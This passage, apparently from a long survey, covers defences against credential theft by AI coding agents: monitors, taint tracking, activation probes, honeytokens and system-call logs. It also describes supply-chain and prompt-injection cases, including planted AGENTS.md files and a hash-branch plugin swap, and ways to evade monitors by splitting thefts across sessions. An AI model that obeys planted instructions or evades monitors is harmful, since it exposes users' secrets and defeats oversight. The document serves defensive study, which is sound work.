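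AgentDrift contains accidental clues that may explain the failure. A program that only counted words could separate the attacked sessions from the harmless ones almost perfectly. The word "2026", for instance, appeared in 74% of the harmless training sessions but under 5% of the attacked ones. A detector can therefore score well by learning how the sessions were written, without learning what a hijacked agent does. Pinjari and Saint-Germain had warned that their results might not carry over to real agents.

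An attacker can also exploit such clues. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the planted tool results, the rebuilt detector's catch rate fell from 79.6% to 53.1%. They did not test whether the longer text would still mislead an agent.

AlignmentCheck, a monitor from the LlamaFirewall safety system, coped much better with the change of data. It asks a language model whether each action serves the user's request. In this test, it received the request and the tool calls but no tool results, much like Anthropic's approval classifier. Abbasi and colleagues ran it on AgentDojo with two models:

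| Model behind the monitor | Hijacked sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.0% | 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88.3% | 3.8% |

The Llama version of the monitor raised alerts about 5 times as often in hijacked sessions as in others, and the Claude version about 23 times as often. If the odds of a theft start at 1 to 10,000, one alert would raise the probability to only about 0.05% with Llama or 0.2% with Claude, so even a good monitor's alert needs support from other evidence. The Claude version flagged 31.3% of the AgentDrift sessions without a successful attack, so a rate measured on one set of sessions may be far off on another. Abbasi and colleagues advise security teams to check a detector's threshold on their own sessions before trusting its alerts.

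### Confirming that data reached the attacker

A suspicious sequence shows that a theft could have happened. To confirm it, an investigator has to find the secret at the other end. Hao and Tan (2026), in *MCP Pitfall Lab*, built a test system that does this automatically. It works as follows:

1. The tester sets up a task with known private data, such as emails, and marks which destinations belong to the attacker.
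2. The agent does the task while the system records every tool it discovers, every call with its arguments, and every result.
3. A program checks whether private data from a protected source appears at one of the attacker's destinations.
4. The attack counts as successful only if the record also links the planted content to that outcome.

The system ignores the agent's own account of the tools it used, because agents can omit or misdescribe them. In one email test, the record of tool calls showed the agent retrieving protected text and then putting the same text in the arguments of an outgoing message. The servers' tool descriptions had shown only that this was possible.

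In another test, an image contained an address chosen by the attacker. The agent read the image and sent a message in all five runs on an unprotected server and all five on a protected one, but only the messages sent on the unprotected server went to the attacker's address. A detector that looked only at which tools ran, and in what order, could not have told the two sets of runs apart.

Hao and Tan ran 2,579 tests with four older OpenAI models, covering thefts and unauthorised actions such as transfers. The attacks succeeded in 31.9% of tests. The success rate was 36.5% for attacks with a single point of entry and 27.3% for those that combined several entry points or steps. Splitting an attack into more steps may hide it better, but it also gives the agent more chances to fail.

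The method works because the tester knows in advance which data is secret and which addresses are hostile. This information isn't given in real sessions, although taint tracking and honeytokens can supply part of it.

### Honest sessions that look like theft

An agent often reads a credential in order to send it somewhere. A GitLab token, for example, is useful only when the agent presents it to GitLab. A theft and a normal login therefore both involve reading a secret and then sending it in a network call, and they differ only in where the secret goes.

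Honest work can look alarming, as a case found by the security company NordLayer shows. According to TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, a quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to examine proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed it to a file containing a GitLab token. The file also held production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the entire file in ten sessions over three weeks, and each time it sent the contents to the outside company that ran the AI model.

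The file was missing from a fresh copy of the project. The assistant then retrieved all the computer's environment variables, which exposed more passwords. Afterwards, it told the engineer that it had leaked secrets and recommended replacing them.

The sessions include a search for credentials, a broad read and a transfer to another company, but no attacker is involved. A monitor that treated the ten reads as independent evidence, each three times as likely under theft, would wrongly put the probability of theft at about 86%. The ten reads should count as roughly one, because a single line in the project's instructions explains them all.

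A block might still have been useful, because the passwords did reach a company that had no need for them. But the remedy is to give the assistant the one token it needs, whereas after a real theft investigators must find the attacker and check what else they took. An alert labelled only "credential theft" would send them in the wrong direction.

Secrets in shell commands are also weaker evidence of theft than they seem, because commands for ordinary work can contain them too. When a user tells Claude Code to stop asking about a command, it saves the exact command in a settings file, including any password typed in it. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found 104,185 copies of such files on public GitHub pages. They contained 2,539 sensitive secrets, in about 2% of the repositories involved, from commands that users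 had approved for ordinary work such as database access. Common scanners miss many of the passwords because they search for the distinctive formats of API keys, and a password in a database command looks like any other word. A monitor that relied on these scanners would also miss those passwords during a theft.

### Thefts spread over days or weeks

An attacker who knows that a monitor examines only the last ten calls can delay the transfer until the credential read is no longer among them. ChainWatch's rule for blocking thefts applies only when at most five calls separate the read from the transfer, and an agent can easily run more searches and tests than that. ClawSentry's session rating reacts to bursts of activity, which a patient attacker can avoid.

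Splitting the theft between sessions works even better. Suppose the agent makes the first three calls of the hijacked session on Monday, saves the password in a project file, and makes the last two calls in a second session on Friday. If the monitor starts afresh each time, the sessions reach 0.27% and 0.09%, both far below the threshold. Such a delay is realistic because planted instructions can survive in an agent's memory or in a file it reads at the start of every session.

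Keeping the evidence for longer would catch this theft, but it would also make honest sessions like those at NordLayer look increasingly suspicious. A monitor could avoid some of that by recording specific facts instead of a running score, for example that a certain file now contains a password. That record would justify examining Friday's push without counting every earlier read against the agent. This requires complete records, but Narayan and colleagues point out that MCP doesn't require anyone to log tool calls.

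An attacker can also spread the work over several agents. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (2026) studies one adversary who plants related instructions for independent agents over time. Each agent's guardrail may detect one suspicious call, slow the session and close the incident. The paper proposes a second check at a shared gateway that carries all the agents' traffic. This check compares sessions for recurring patterns of tool use, similarly written prompts and similar timing.

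In a controlled benchmark that the researchers built themselves, the method linked related attacks much better than comparing the guardrails' risk scores or giving batches of sessions to a language model. The researchers intend it to supplement checks on single sessions. The method needs a gateway that handles every agent's traffic. A company could install one for its own developers, but it could not spot an attacker who used a different company's agent for each step.

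## May 2025 to September 2026: following a secret from the file to the network

A monitor that scores suspicious behaviour, even one that models the order of tool calls, can only estimate how likely a theft is. A harness can instead try to establish whether a call's contents came from a secret and whether untrusted text led the model to make the call. In the hijacked five-call session, the first check would identify the numbers in the pushed branch as the database password, even if the push looked ordinary.

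Taint tracking, long used in conventional software, labels data by its origin and follows it through the program. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes a growing group of defences that apply this technique to agents.

### FIDES: two labels and a check before each call

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present a system called FIDES, which they built at Microsoft. It gives each piece of data two labels:

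- **Confidentiality** lists the people who may read the data.
- **Integrity** records whether the data is trusted or an attacker could have written it.

When the agent combines data, the result gets the stricter label. If Ana and Ben may read one file, and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both. A text that mixes trusted and untrusted material is untrusted.

Before each tool call, the harness can apply two rules:

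1. A call with serious consequences may run only if everything that led to it is trusted.
2. A call may send data only to people who are allowed to read it. If *S* is the set of permitted readers and *R* the set of recipients, every member of *R* must be in *S*.

The second rule would have stopped Invariant Labs' addition tool from receiving the SSH key, because the server's owner is not a permitted reader. The first rule would stop an agent from running the command in a false Sentry report, however convincing, because a stranger could have written the report. It would also stop the agent from running a command in a genuine report.

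Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so the first rule would not treat a poisoned description as an attacker's text. The second rule would still limit what the attacker could steal.

### Why labels spread too far

In an ordinary program, a tracker can follow a value from one memory location to the next. This doesn't work for a language model, because the model can reword its input or act on it without repeating any of it, and the harness can't determine which parts of the input produced a given sentence.

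The simplest safe assumption is that everything the model writes depends on everything it has read, so labels spread quickly. In the harmless five-call session, the conversation becomes untrusted when the agent reads the issue and confidential when it reads the password. After that, the harness would refuse to run the tests or push the fix to a public repository, even if the branch contained nothing secret.

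FIDES limits this by hiding data from the model. If a tool returns something with a stricter label than the conversation has so far, the harness stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool, and the harness fills in the value after checking its label. An agent could log in to a test database this way without the password entering the conversation. If the agent then tried to put the same variable in a public branch, the harness would block the call.

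Sometimes the agent's next step depends on what a variable contains. FIDES can use a second model, which has no tools, to read the contents and answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. An attacker's text might make the answer wrong, but a yes or no can't contain new instructions. A policy can therefore allow the agent to act on it, while a free-text answer stays untrusted.

This works best when the agent can plan its work without reading the untrusted text. It is harder to apply when the agent is fixing a bug that a stranger reported, because what the agent should do depends on the details of the report.

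### What FIDES stopped and what it cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES, and 20 against AgentDojo's tool filter. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against the ordinary agent or FIDES. These counts exclude cases that AgentDojo recorded as successful but the researchers judged unsuccessful after inspecting them.

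The perfect score depended on accurate labels. The researchers marked as untrusted every field that any of the benchmark's attackers could write to, and a company can't know all of those fields in advance. If someone marks an attacker's text as trusted, the first rule lets it through.

The checks also prevented a lot of legitimate work. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack:

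| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

On average across the four groups, checks cut the ordinary agent's completion rate from about 84% to 42%, and hiding data raised it to only 50%. Some of the remaining loss came from GPT-4o's trouble with variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

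FIDES also failed several banking tasks by design, because they asked the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the rules forbid when the file is untrusted. Developers often ask coding agents to do the same with a project's setup notes, so FIDES might block a similar share of coding tasks, though the benchmark doesn't cover coding.

The guarantee covers only direct transfers of data. An attacker who can see which tools an agent calls might still infer something about a secret. To prevent that, the harness would have to forbid almost all publicly visible actions once the agent had read something confidential.

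Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES as part of its Agent Framework in May 2026. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes how to use such labels with GitHub Copilot's command-line agent and MCP. The harness would ask the user only when it mattered, for example when an action might reveal information to someone who didn't already have access. With precise labels, it would ask before a push that contained a password but not before one that contained only a bug fix. Precise labels are still difficult to achieve, and *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that existing tracking methods slow agents down substantially.

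### NeuroTaint: looking for influence after the session

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, try to work out what actually influenced a call. Their program, NeuroTaint, analyses the log after a session and tries to link each sensitive call to something the agent read earlier:

1. It looks in the call's arguments for a random marker that it attached to the source text during the session.
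2. It measures how much wording the source and the arguments share.
3. It compares their meaning, first using the whole source and then short passages, so that a long web page doesn't obscure one planted sentence.
4. If it finds no shared content, it replaces the source with neutral text and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call.

The fourth step is meant for cases where the agent obeyed a text without copying it. NeuroTaint doesn't run the agent again, so the result is a model's estimate of what would have happened.

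NeuroTaint also saves labels with anything the agent writes to memory. If an agent stores a password on Monday and sends it out on Friday, NeuroTaint can connect the two sessions, provided it recorded both.

To test the program, Cai and colleagues built TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. Text from a source reaches or influences a sensitive call in only half of them. They compared NeuroTaint with FIDES using F1, which combines precision, the share of a detector's alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of real cases it finds. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a detector must do well on both to get a high F1.

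| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 0.921 | 0.935 | 0.928 |
| FIDES | 0.505 | 0.540 | 0.522 |
| Flagging every scenario | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.667 |

FIDES scored lower than a detector that simply flagged everything, which suggests the test did not suit it. Costa and colleagues designed FIDES to block forbidden calls, whereas TaintBench measures whether a detector can tell which text influenced a call. FIDES also flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, perhaps because of how the researchers connected it. Leaving those four out raises its F1 only to about 0.58, so they don't explain most of the gap.

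The types of scenario explain more:

| Scenario | Cases | NeuroTaint correct | FIDES correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source changes the agent's decision without being copied | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Influence crosses sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Agent rewords the text over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Source and sensitive call both occur, but are unrelated | 140 | 139 | 46 |
| Source and call share a topic, but are unrelated | 14 | 0 | 5 |

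FIDES made most of its errors by treating any path from a source to a sensitive call as a sign of influence. NeuroTaint mostly missed texts that the agent had reworded several times, and it wrongly flagged all 14 cases in which the source and the call only shared a topic. Those 14 cases are a small part of TaintBench, but they resemble normal programming. An agent that reads an issue about a login page and then edits the login code will almost always produce text on the same topic as the issue.

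A second review might remove many of these false alarms. When Claude Opus 4.6 examined the 203 scenarios that NeuroTaint had flagged, it dismissed all 16 false alarms and kept 179 of the 187 correct flags.

Cai and colleagues wrote and labelled the scenarios themselves. Two of them checked every scenario independently, and the team fixed the labels before comparing the detectors, so it could not adjust them to suit the results. But they chose the scenarios to cover the kinds of influence NeuroTaint was designed to find. On the independent InjecAgent benchmark, the two systems were nearly equal, with F1 scores of 0.994 and 0.993 on the basic version.

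The study also left out attacks through images and disguised characters, so Ghostcommit, which hid its instruction in an image and turned passwords into numbers, would be a useful test. Comparing wording or meaning would probably not match the numbers to the passwords, but the fourth step might.

### Reading the model's activations

In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, Chauhan and Revankar (2026) studied three ways to detect a credential leak. The first examines a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. A model may encode a password before writing it, so searching the output for the password would find nothing. The activations might still show that the model is about to use the password.

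The detector reads the activations in the last quarter of the model's layers, at the end of the prompt. It reads them there because a model processes text in order, so the activations at the password can't reflect an attacker's request that comes later. The detector measures how far the activations differ from those for harmless prompts, and a small neural network uses the differences to classify the prompt.

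Chauhan and Revankar report its accuracy as AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless case. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the activation detector reached 0.998, compared with 0.73 for a search for the credential's text. It also kept working when the attacker asked for encodings that were not in its training data.

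Its false positive rate was 1.5%. If one prompt in 10,000 involved a theft, this rate would produce about 150 false alarms for each theft. The researchers also knew where the credentials were in each prompt. They caution that near-perfect scores in such controlled tests need independent replication.

Most developers could not use this method themselves, since companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI don't give customers access to their models' activations. Those companies could run it on their own servers. The method may also give little warning. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) reports that probes can identify a leaking call before it runs, but only shortly before.

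### Planting fake credentials

The second method uses honeytokens, which are fake credentials that the harness places in the text the model reads. If one appears in the agent's output, the harness detects that the agent has disclosed something it should have kept private.

A fake credential has to look real, or an attacker can avoid it. Chauhan and Revankar generated theirs from the typical letter patterns of each kind of credential. They added random noise to the pattern counts to limit how much any single real credential could influence the generator.

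If the conversation contains *m* real credentials and *k* fakes, and an attacker takes one at random, the chance of detection is *k* / (*m* + *k*) × (1 − *β*), where *β* is the chance that the detector misses a leaked fake. With one real credential, nine fakes and a 1% miss rate, the harness would catch about 89% of these thefts. The formula doesn't hold if the attacker can tell which credential is real, for instance because a nearby line of code uses it to open the database.

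In single-prompt tests, searching the output for honeytokens caught only 30% of attacks but raised no false alarms, so a honeytoken alert is much stronger evidence than a high risk score.

The alert can still occur without a theft. In the NordLayer case, nobody was stealing anything, but the assistant sent an entire file of passwords to the company that ran its model. A fake password in that file would have been sent too. An attempt to log in with the fake password would be better evidence of an attacker, but it would come after the theft.

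### Adding up small leaks

The third method targets attackers who extract a secret a little at a time. A model estimates how many bits of information about the secret each response revealed, and the system keeps a running total. The system blocks a response that brings the total to a set budget, which was 10 bits in the main test.

The estimate comes from comparing the real secret with 16 decoys. The more clearly the response points to the real one, the higher the estimate, up to log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits. Even the most revealing responses would therefore need three turns to reach the budget. This check would miss an agent that sends a whole SSH key in one message, so the system needs the other two methods for large, sudden leaks.

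Chauhan and Revankar tested the running total on 50 artificial conversations of 20 turns each, with between four and eight attempts to extract part of a secret:

| Method | Conversations in which it detected the theft |
|---|---|
| Searching each response for the secret | 0% |
| Honeytokens | 6% |
| LlamaGuard, a safety model that judges each turn separately | 12% |
| Running total with a 10-bit budget | 90% |

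The test used only 50 conversations, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. The running total caused no false blocks, but every conversation contained an attack, so this is weak evidence about how often it would block long sessions without an attack. The running total missed thefts that began early and stopped before it reached the budget. An attacker could also reset the total by starting a new conversation.

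The tests of all three methods covered only the model's written replies, not secrets passed as tool-call arguments. This is the most serious limitation for coding agents, because both Invariant Labs' addition tool and GhostSplice stole keys through arguments. Chauhan and Revankar recommend searching arguments for honeytokens and counting leaks in them before the harness runs a call, but they haven't tested this.

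### What the operating system records

A tool-call log can also miss a theft entirely, because it doesn't record what an installed package's code does. But that code can open a file or contact the network only by making a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system.

Suppose an agent calls a tool that reports a project's status, and the tool's server also steals a cloud key. The tool-call log shows an ordinary request and a correct answer, but the system calls show the server opening the key file, reading it, connecting to an outside address and sending data.

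In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much these records help. They ran Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 in 4,047 sessions, each in its own container (an isolated environment), and recorded about 3,500 system calls per session. Some attacks came from altered versions of 31 real MCP servers, and others from planted files, web pages, memories or the user's own request. The credentials were fake. An attack took effect in 1,358 sessions.

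The researchers gave ten detectors the agent's records (the conversation, tool calls and tool descriptions), the system calls, or both. The table shows the average AUROC for four kinds of attack when the detectors had trained on similar examples:

| Attack | Agent's records | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly copying a credential through a log file | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Reading a credential directly | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.978 |
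| Sending data to a different address | 0.791 | 0.794 | 0.871 |
| Planting a reference in retrieved text | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |

System calls helped most when a server secretly copied a credential, because the agent's own records contained almost no trace of the copying. They were least useful for planted references, which change what the agent writes but hardly affect what the computer does.

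King and colleagues also tested the detectors on attack families left out of their training. XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, scored 0.703 with the agent's records, 0.750 with system calls and 0.850 with both. The best result was 0.922, from a small Llama model trained on system calls alone. Adding the agent's records lowered that model's score to 0.791.

Simple rules did little better than guessing. Falco, a widely used program that looks for suspicious system calls, scored 0.572 with its standard rules. Harmless and malicious sessions looked much alike, each typically starting seven programs. CrowdStrike had the same trouble telling the SANDWORM_MODE worm from normal development.

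The detectors can also learn accidental details, as those trained on AgentDrift did. When King and colleagues switched to a different agent and model, one detector's score fell to 0.662. It had relied on the number of temporary files. Claude Code always created these files, but the new agent often didn't. Three other detectors still scored above 0.84.

System calls are weaker evidence of what left the machine. Programs usually encrypt data before sending it, so a record may show that a process read a key and then contacted an unfamiliar server without showing that it sent the key. King and colleagues also tested only agents in containers, and analyzed each session only after it had ended. They didn't test agents built into code editors, which many developers use.

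### What each method needs and can prove

| Method | Access needed | What it can establish | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | The harness, with correct labels on the data | No direct transfer of labelled data to a forbidden recipient through a checked call | Before the secret leaves |
| NeuroTaint | The full log, including the model's reasoning | A probable link between a text and a later call | After the session |
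| Activation detector | The model's internals | That the model is probably about to reveal a credential | Before the model writes |
| Honeytokens | The text the model reads, plus its output or a record of login attempts | That a planted credential was disclosed or used | Before sending, if the harness checks the output; after the theft, if it waits for a login |
| Running total | Every response in the conversation | An estimate of how much has leaked | After the first parts leave, but possibly before the rest |
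| System calls | The computer or container | Which files a program opened and which addresses it contacted | After the session, as tested |

Only FIDES offers a guarantee, but it also blocks some of the developer's tasks. The guarantee doesn't extend past the tool call, so it doesn't cover a key stolen by a package's install script. System calls can reveal what the script did, but a developer who learns of it after the session still has to replace the key. Keeping the key outside the agent's environment would prevent the script from reaching it.

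## September to December 2026: tampered components and credentials kept out of reach

Install scripts can run an attacker's code without a tool call, and so can the editor extensions, plugins and MCP servers that coding agents depend on. Many of these components run as ordinary programs with the developer's permissions. TrustFall showed that a project's configuration file could start a malicious server. In autumn 2026, similar problems appeared in components that developers had good reason to trust, including Anthropic's extension for code editors.

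### A backdoor in the Claude Code extension

On 29 October 2026, Cursor's extension marketplace distributed a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. Cursor's *Security notice* reported that at most 5,000 users were affected and named version 2.1.313. The notice later listed version 2.1.312 as well, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cursor* (2026).

The attacker had inserted 66 lines in front of the extension's normal code and changed nothing else, as OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) explains. The added code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, so the developer didn't have to use Claude Code at all. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* describes what it did:

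1. It added the attacker's SSH key to the list of keys that may log in to the developer's account.
2. It opened a connection to the attacker's server, through which the attacker could connect back to the machine.
3. It installed a background script that retried the connection about every 60 seconds and survived a restart.
4. It sent the attacker a description of the machine, including the username, the Git email address and the names of up to 40 environment variables that looked like keys or passwords.

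The code sent the variables' names but not their values. The names show which machines hold cloud keys or API tokens, so the attacker could use the list to decide which machines to break into first.

The attacker could not have logged in to most machines. The stolen login works only if the computer's SSH service is running, and turning that on requires administrator rights, which the extension usually lacked. On Macs, a faulty check often made the code skip the attempt to turn it on. But a Mac that already allowed remote logins was fully exposed, and the background script remained after the developer uninstalled the extension. Cursor therefore advised affected users to replace every credential accessible from the machine.

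Reports disagree about whether the tampered version also reached Open VSX, the Eclipse Foundation's public marketplace, which supplies other editors such as Windsurf. OpenSourceMalware says its sample came from there. But *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* (Hall, 2026), an advisory from Phorion, the Mac security company that discovered the attack, places it on Cursor's marketplace. A researcher at Manifold Security also disputes that the Open VSX copy was malicious. The Open VSX release remains unconfirmed, although the Cursor release is well established. If Open VSX did distribute the tampered version, Cursor's figure of 5,000 would leave out users of other editors.

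How the attacker published the extension is also unclear. Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) reports that Anthropic told Microsoft its systems were intact, and that Microsoft found no malicious copy on its own marketplace or on npm. Cursor replaced its access keys and rebuilt its marketplace, which is consistent with a break-in there but doesn't prove one.

Neither an approval classifier nor a system that labels the agent's data would have detected this attack. Software that monitors the whole machine would have been more likely to catch it, because a coding extension rarely needs to add a login key. But even a quick alert would have come after the code had started running.

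### Plugin4Shell: a pin that agents did not check

Developers can guard against malicious updates by pinning a component, which means fixing it to a reviewed version. Plugin marketplaces for coding agents do this with Git, the standard system for storing versions of code. Git identifies each version by a 40-character hash of its contents, so altered code should have a different hash.

On 17 September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* revealed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned version without checking that they had received it. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* explains how an attacker who controls a plugin's repository could exploit this in the first three:

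1. The marketplace reviews a harmless version of the plugin and pins its hash.
2. The attacker creates a branch (a separate line of versions) whose name is that same hash, fills it with malicious code and makes it the repository's default.
3. The agent asks Git for the hash, and Git can return the branch of that name instead.
4. The agent records a successful installation of the reviewed version and runs the malicious one.

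Gemini CLI had a different flaw with the same result. Claude Code and Codex also update plugins automatically, so when a marketplace pinned a new version, the swap could reach people who had installed the plugin long before.

The flaw is serious because it defeats a precaution that careful companies rely on. Taking over a plugin's repository is realistic. In earlier research, AIR, which sells its own plugin marketplace and filter, found 925 hijacked skills that had reached 134,000 agents. AIR calls the new flaw the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, but attackers had already used the Cline and SANDWORM_MODE routes.

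GitHub rejects branch names that look like hashes, so the branch trick doesn't work there, but Bitbucket and privately run Git servers allow them. The number of people at risk from this version of the attack therefore depends on how many plugins come from those hosts, and is probably well below the number who use the agents. A marketplace could accept only plugins hosted on GitHub, but that would not fix Gemini CLI.

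The fix has to be made in the agent, which must compare the version it received with the pinned hash. Anthropic added this fix in Claude Code 2.1.179, and OpenAI added it in Codex 0.146.0. When AIR published its findings, Microsoft had not fixed Copilot, and Google had retired Gemini CLI without fixing it, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026).

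### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

A plain text file can also lead an agent to install a malicious component. In October 2026, Forever Security, a company that monitors AI agents, found a planted AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder. The file looked like routine engineering guidelines, but it included instructions near the end to install a malicious npm package called function-color. Forever's software stopped the customer's agent before the package ran.

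Websites can save files to the Downloads folder without a click. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that Chrome, Edge and Firefox allow this by default and show only a notification, while Brave asks first. The attack also requires someone to start an agent in that folder, which half of Forever's customers do at least sometimes, according to Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier*. Forever demonstrated delivery through a website but could not establish how the customer's file had arrived.

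The researchers then gave the attacker's file to Codex. Whatever task they set, Codex first added a new tool server to its own settings, and starting that server installed the package. Those settings apply to the whole computer, so every later session, in any folder, would start the attacker's program without needing the planted text or a tool call.

For Claude Code, the researchers wrote a different file. It presented a small settings change as a company's internal gateway, but the change sent Claude Code's traffic to a server they controlled. Each request carried the user's login token, which they could use to take over the account. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) gives these results:

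| Agent and file | What happened | Share of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, the attacker's file | It ran the planted program | More than 90% |
| Claude Code, Forever's file | It redirected its traffic and exposed the login token | About 50% |
| Claude Code, Forever's file | The researchers also ran code in the same session | About 20% |

The two agents' rates aren't comparable, because the files and goals differed. Forever ran the tests itself, and most of the Codex attempts used a harmless program that opened a calculator. The real package ran only once, on an isolated machine. It belongs to a malware campaign against Windows, but the planted command used a macOS program, so it's unclear how much damage the package would have done to the customer.

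The file's length, 13 KB, seems to have helped, since agents tend to refuse a short request to install the same package. Forever doesn't expect a patch, because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md file in its folder is working as designed. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* summarises Forever's advice to avoid starting agents in Downloads and to read any instruction file that someone else might have written.

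Deleting the file after an attack is not enough, because the changed settings remain. Matsuoka (2026) makes the same point in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* about attacks that plant instructions in an agent's memory or plugins. Removing the message that triggers such an attack leaves the planted instructions in place for the next attack.

### How often MCP servers change under the same name

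When Invariant Labs warned in 2025 that a server could change its tools after approval, nobody had measured how often servers changed. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected the entire public MCP registry as it stood in August 2026, with 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. For the 8,900 servers with more than one version, he compared each version with the next:

| Change between versions | Share of the 8,900 servers |
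|---|---|
| Any change to the description, packages or network address | 51.1% |
| A silent change, in which the identifiers stayed the same but the meaning or destination changed | 40.6% |
| A move to a different host under the same name | 4.2% (370 servers) |

Most silent changes are probably harmless, since even correcting a typo in a description counts as one. The 370 moves matter more because an agent would start sending its requests and any data in them to a different computer without notice. Kraishan expects that most were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor the agent can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

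Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day, perhaps because publishers often correct a new listing soon after posting it. Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious security weakness. Kraishan suggests that careless maintenance explains both, and the correlation doesn't show that the changes caused the weaknesses.

The registry does not store tool descriptions, the part that matters most for tool poisoning. A server can rewrite all of them without the registry recording any change, so the true rate of change is probably higher than the census shows.

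Kraishan also searched the source code of 14,353 servers for known weaknesses. About 11% had at least one serious finding, or roughly 7.6% after he corrected for false alarms. Most of these servers accepted network connections without proper authentication. The scanner found no tool poisoning.

The scanner's count of zero could be too low. It searched for poisoning in tool definitions, but recovered those from only 4,238 of 13,051 repositories. It also looked for known patterns, so it could have missed disguised instructions. Because it flagged no examples, Kraishan had nothing to check by hand and could not measure how well it recognises this kind of attack. Still, the result suggests that openly worded poisoning, like Invariant Labs' addition tool, is rare in the public registry.

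### What 22% of flagged servers means

A November study by Ox Security appears to contradict this. Ox analysed 542,207 software components between July and October 2026, including npm and PyPI packages, MCP servers and agent skills. It found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22% of flagged MCP servers, Infosecurity Magazine reports.

The 22% is a share of the servers that Ox had already flagged as suspicious. If a company examined 10,000 servers, flagged 500, and found planted instructions in 22% of those, that would be 110 servers, or 1.1% of the total. Converting Ox's percentage into a share of all MCP servers would require knowing how many it flagged.

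Both studies can therefore be right. They also used different detectors, and Kraishan could scan only servers with public source code. Ox found that 67% of MCP servers ran on the publisher's own computers, where nobody else can verify which code is running.

Ox's figures are more useful for comparing methods of attack. Among flagged MCP servers, 16% ran code when someone installed or loaded them, and 22% relied on planted instructions. For flagged skills, the figures were 0% and 26%. A scanner that looks only for malicious code would miss many of these attacks.

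Ox also reports that 82% of the malicious servers were malicious in the first version it observed, so a warning about later changes would come too late for most of them.

### Signing, pinning and renewed approval

Package registries have spent years developing protections that the MCP registry largely lacks. One is signing, in which a publisher marks a file with a secret key so that anyone can check who published it and whether it has changed since. If Cursor's editor had accepted only extensions signed with Anthropic's key, it would have rejected a copy altered after signing.

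A signature doesn't show that the code is safe. An attacker who steals the signing key or gets into the publisher's build system can sign malware, and a stranger can sign an imitation under a different name. TechRepublic's *77 Counterfeit Open VSX Extensions Collected Developer and CI/CD Data* describes a campaign of such imitations. In 2025, Open VSX began scanning extensions at publication, as the Eclipse Foundation announced in *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025). These scans can catch some malware regardless of who signed it.

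Pinning protects against a different problem, a safe component that later becomes malicious. A developer who pinned the previous versions and waited a day before updating would have avoided three of the attacks described earlier. The tampered Claude Code extension was available for about 11 hours, and Cline's unauthorised release and the Nx packages for less time. But waiting would also delay urgent security fixes, including the ones for Plugin4Shell.

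Pinning does not protect against a component that was malicious from the start, as most of Ox's were. Developers also cannot pin the code of a remote MCP server, because the publisher can change it without changing the address or tool descriptions. Files such as AGENTS.md need separate protection, and NVIDIA recommends monitoring them for unexpected changes.

A harness can also ask for approval again when a component changes, but it has to ignore minor changes to avoid approval fatigue. In Kraishan's census of 37,160 updates, about one in eight changed a description, but only about one in 84 moved to a different host. He recommends asking for approval again after a move, because moves are rare and are the change most like a takeover. A malicious description would still get through unless the harness checked it some other way.

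Approval offers little protection if people give it automatically. Gal Weizman of Forever argued in Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) that everyone accepts the prompt to trust a project because the agent is unusable unless they do.

### Sandboxes and limits on outgoing traffic

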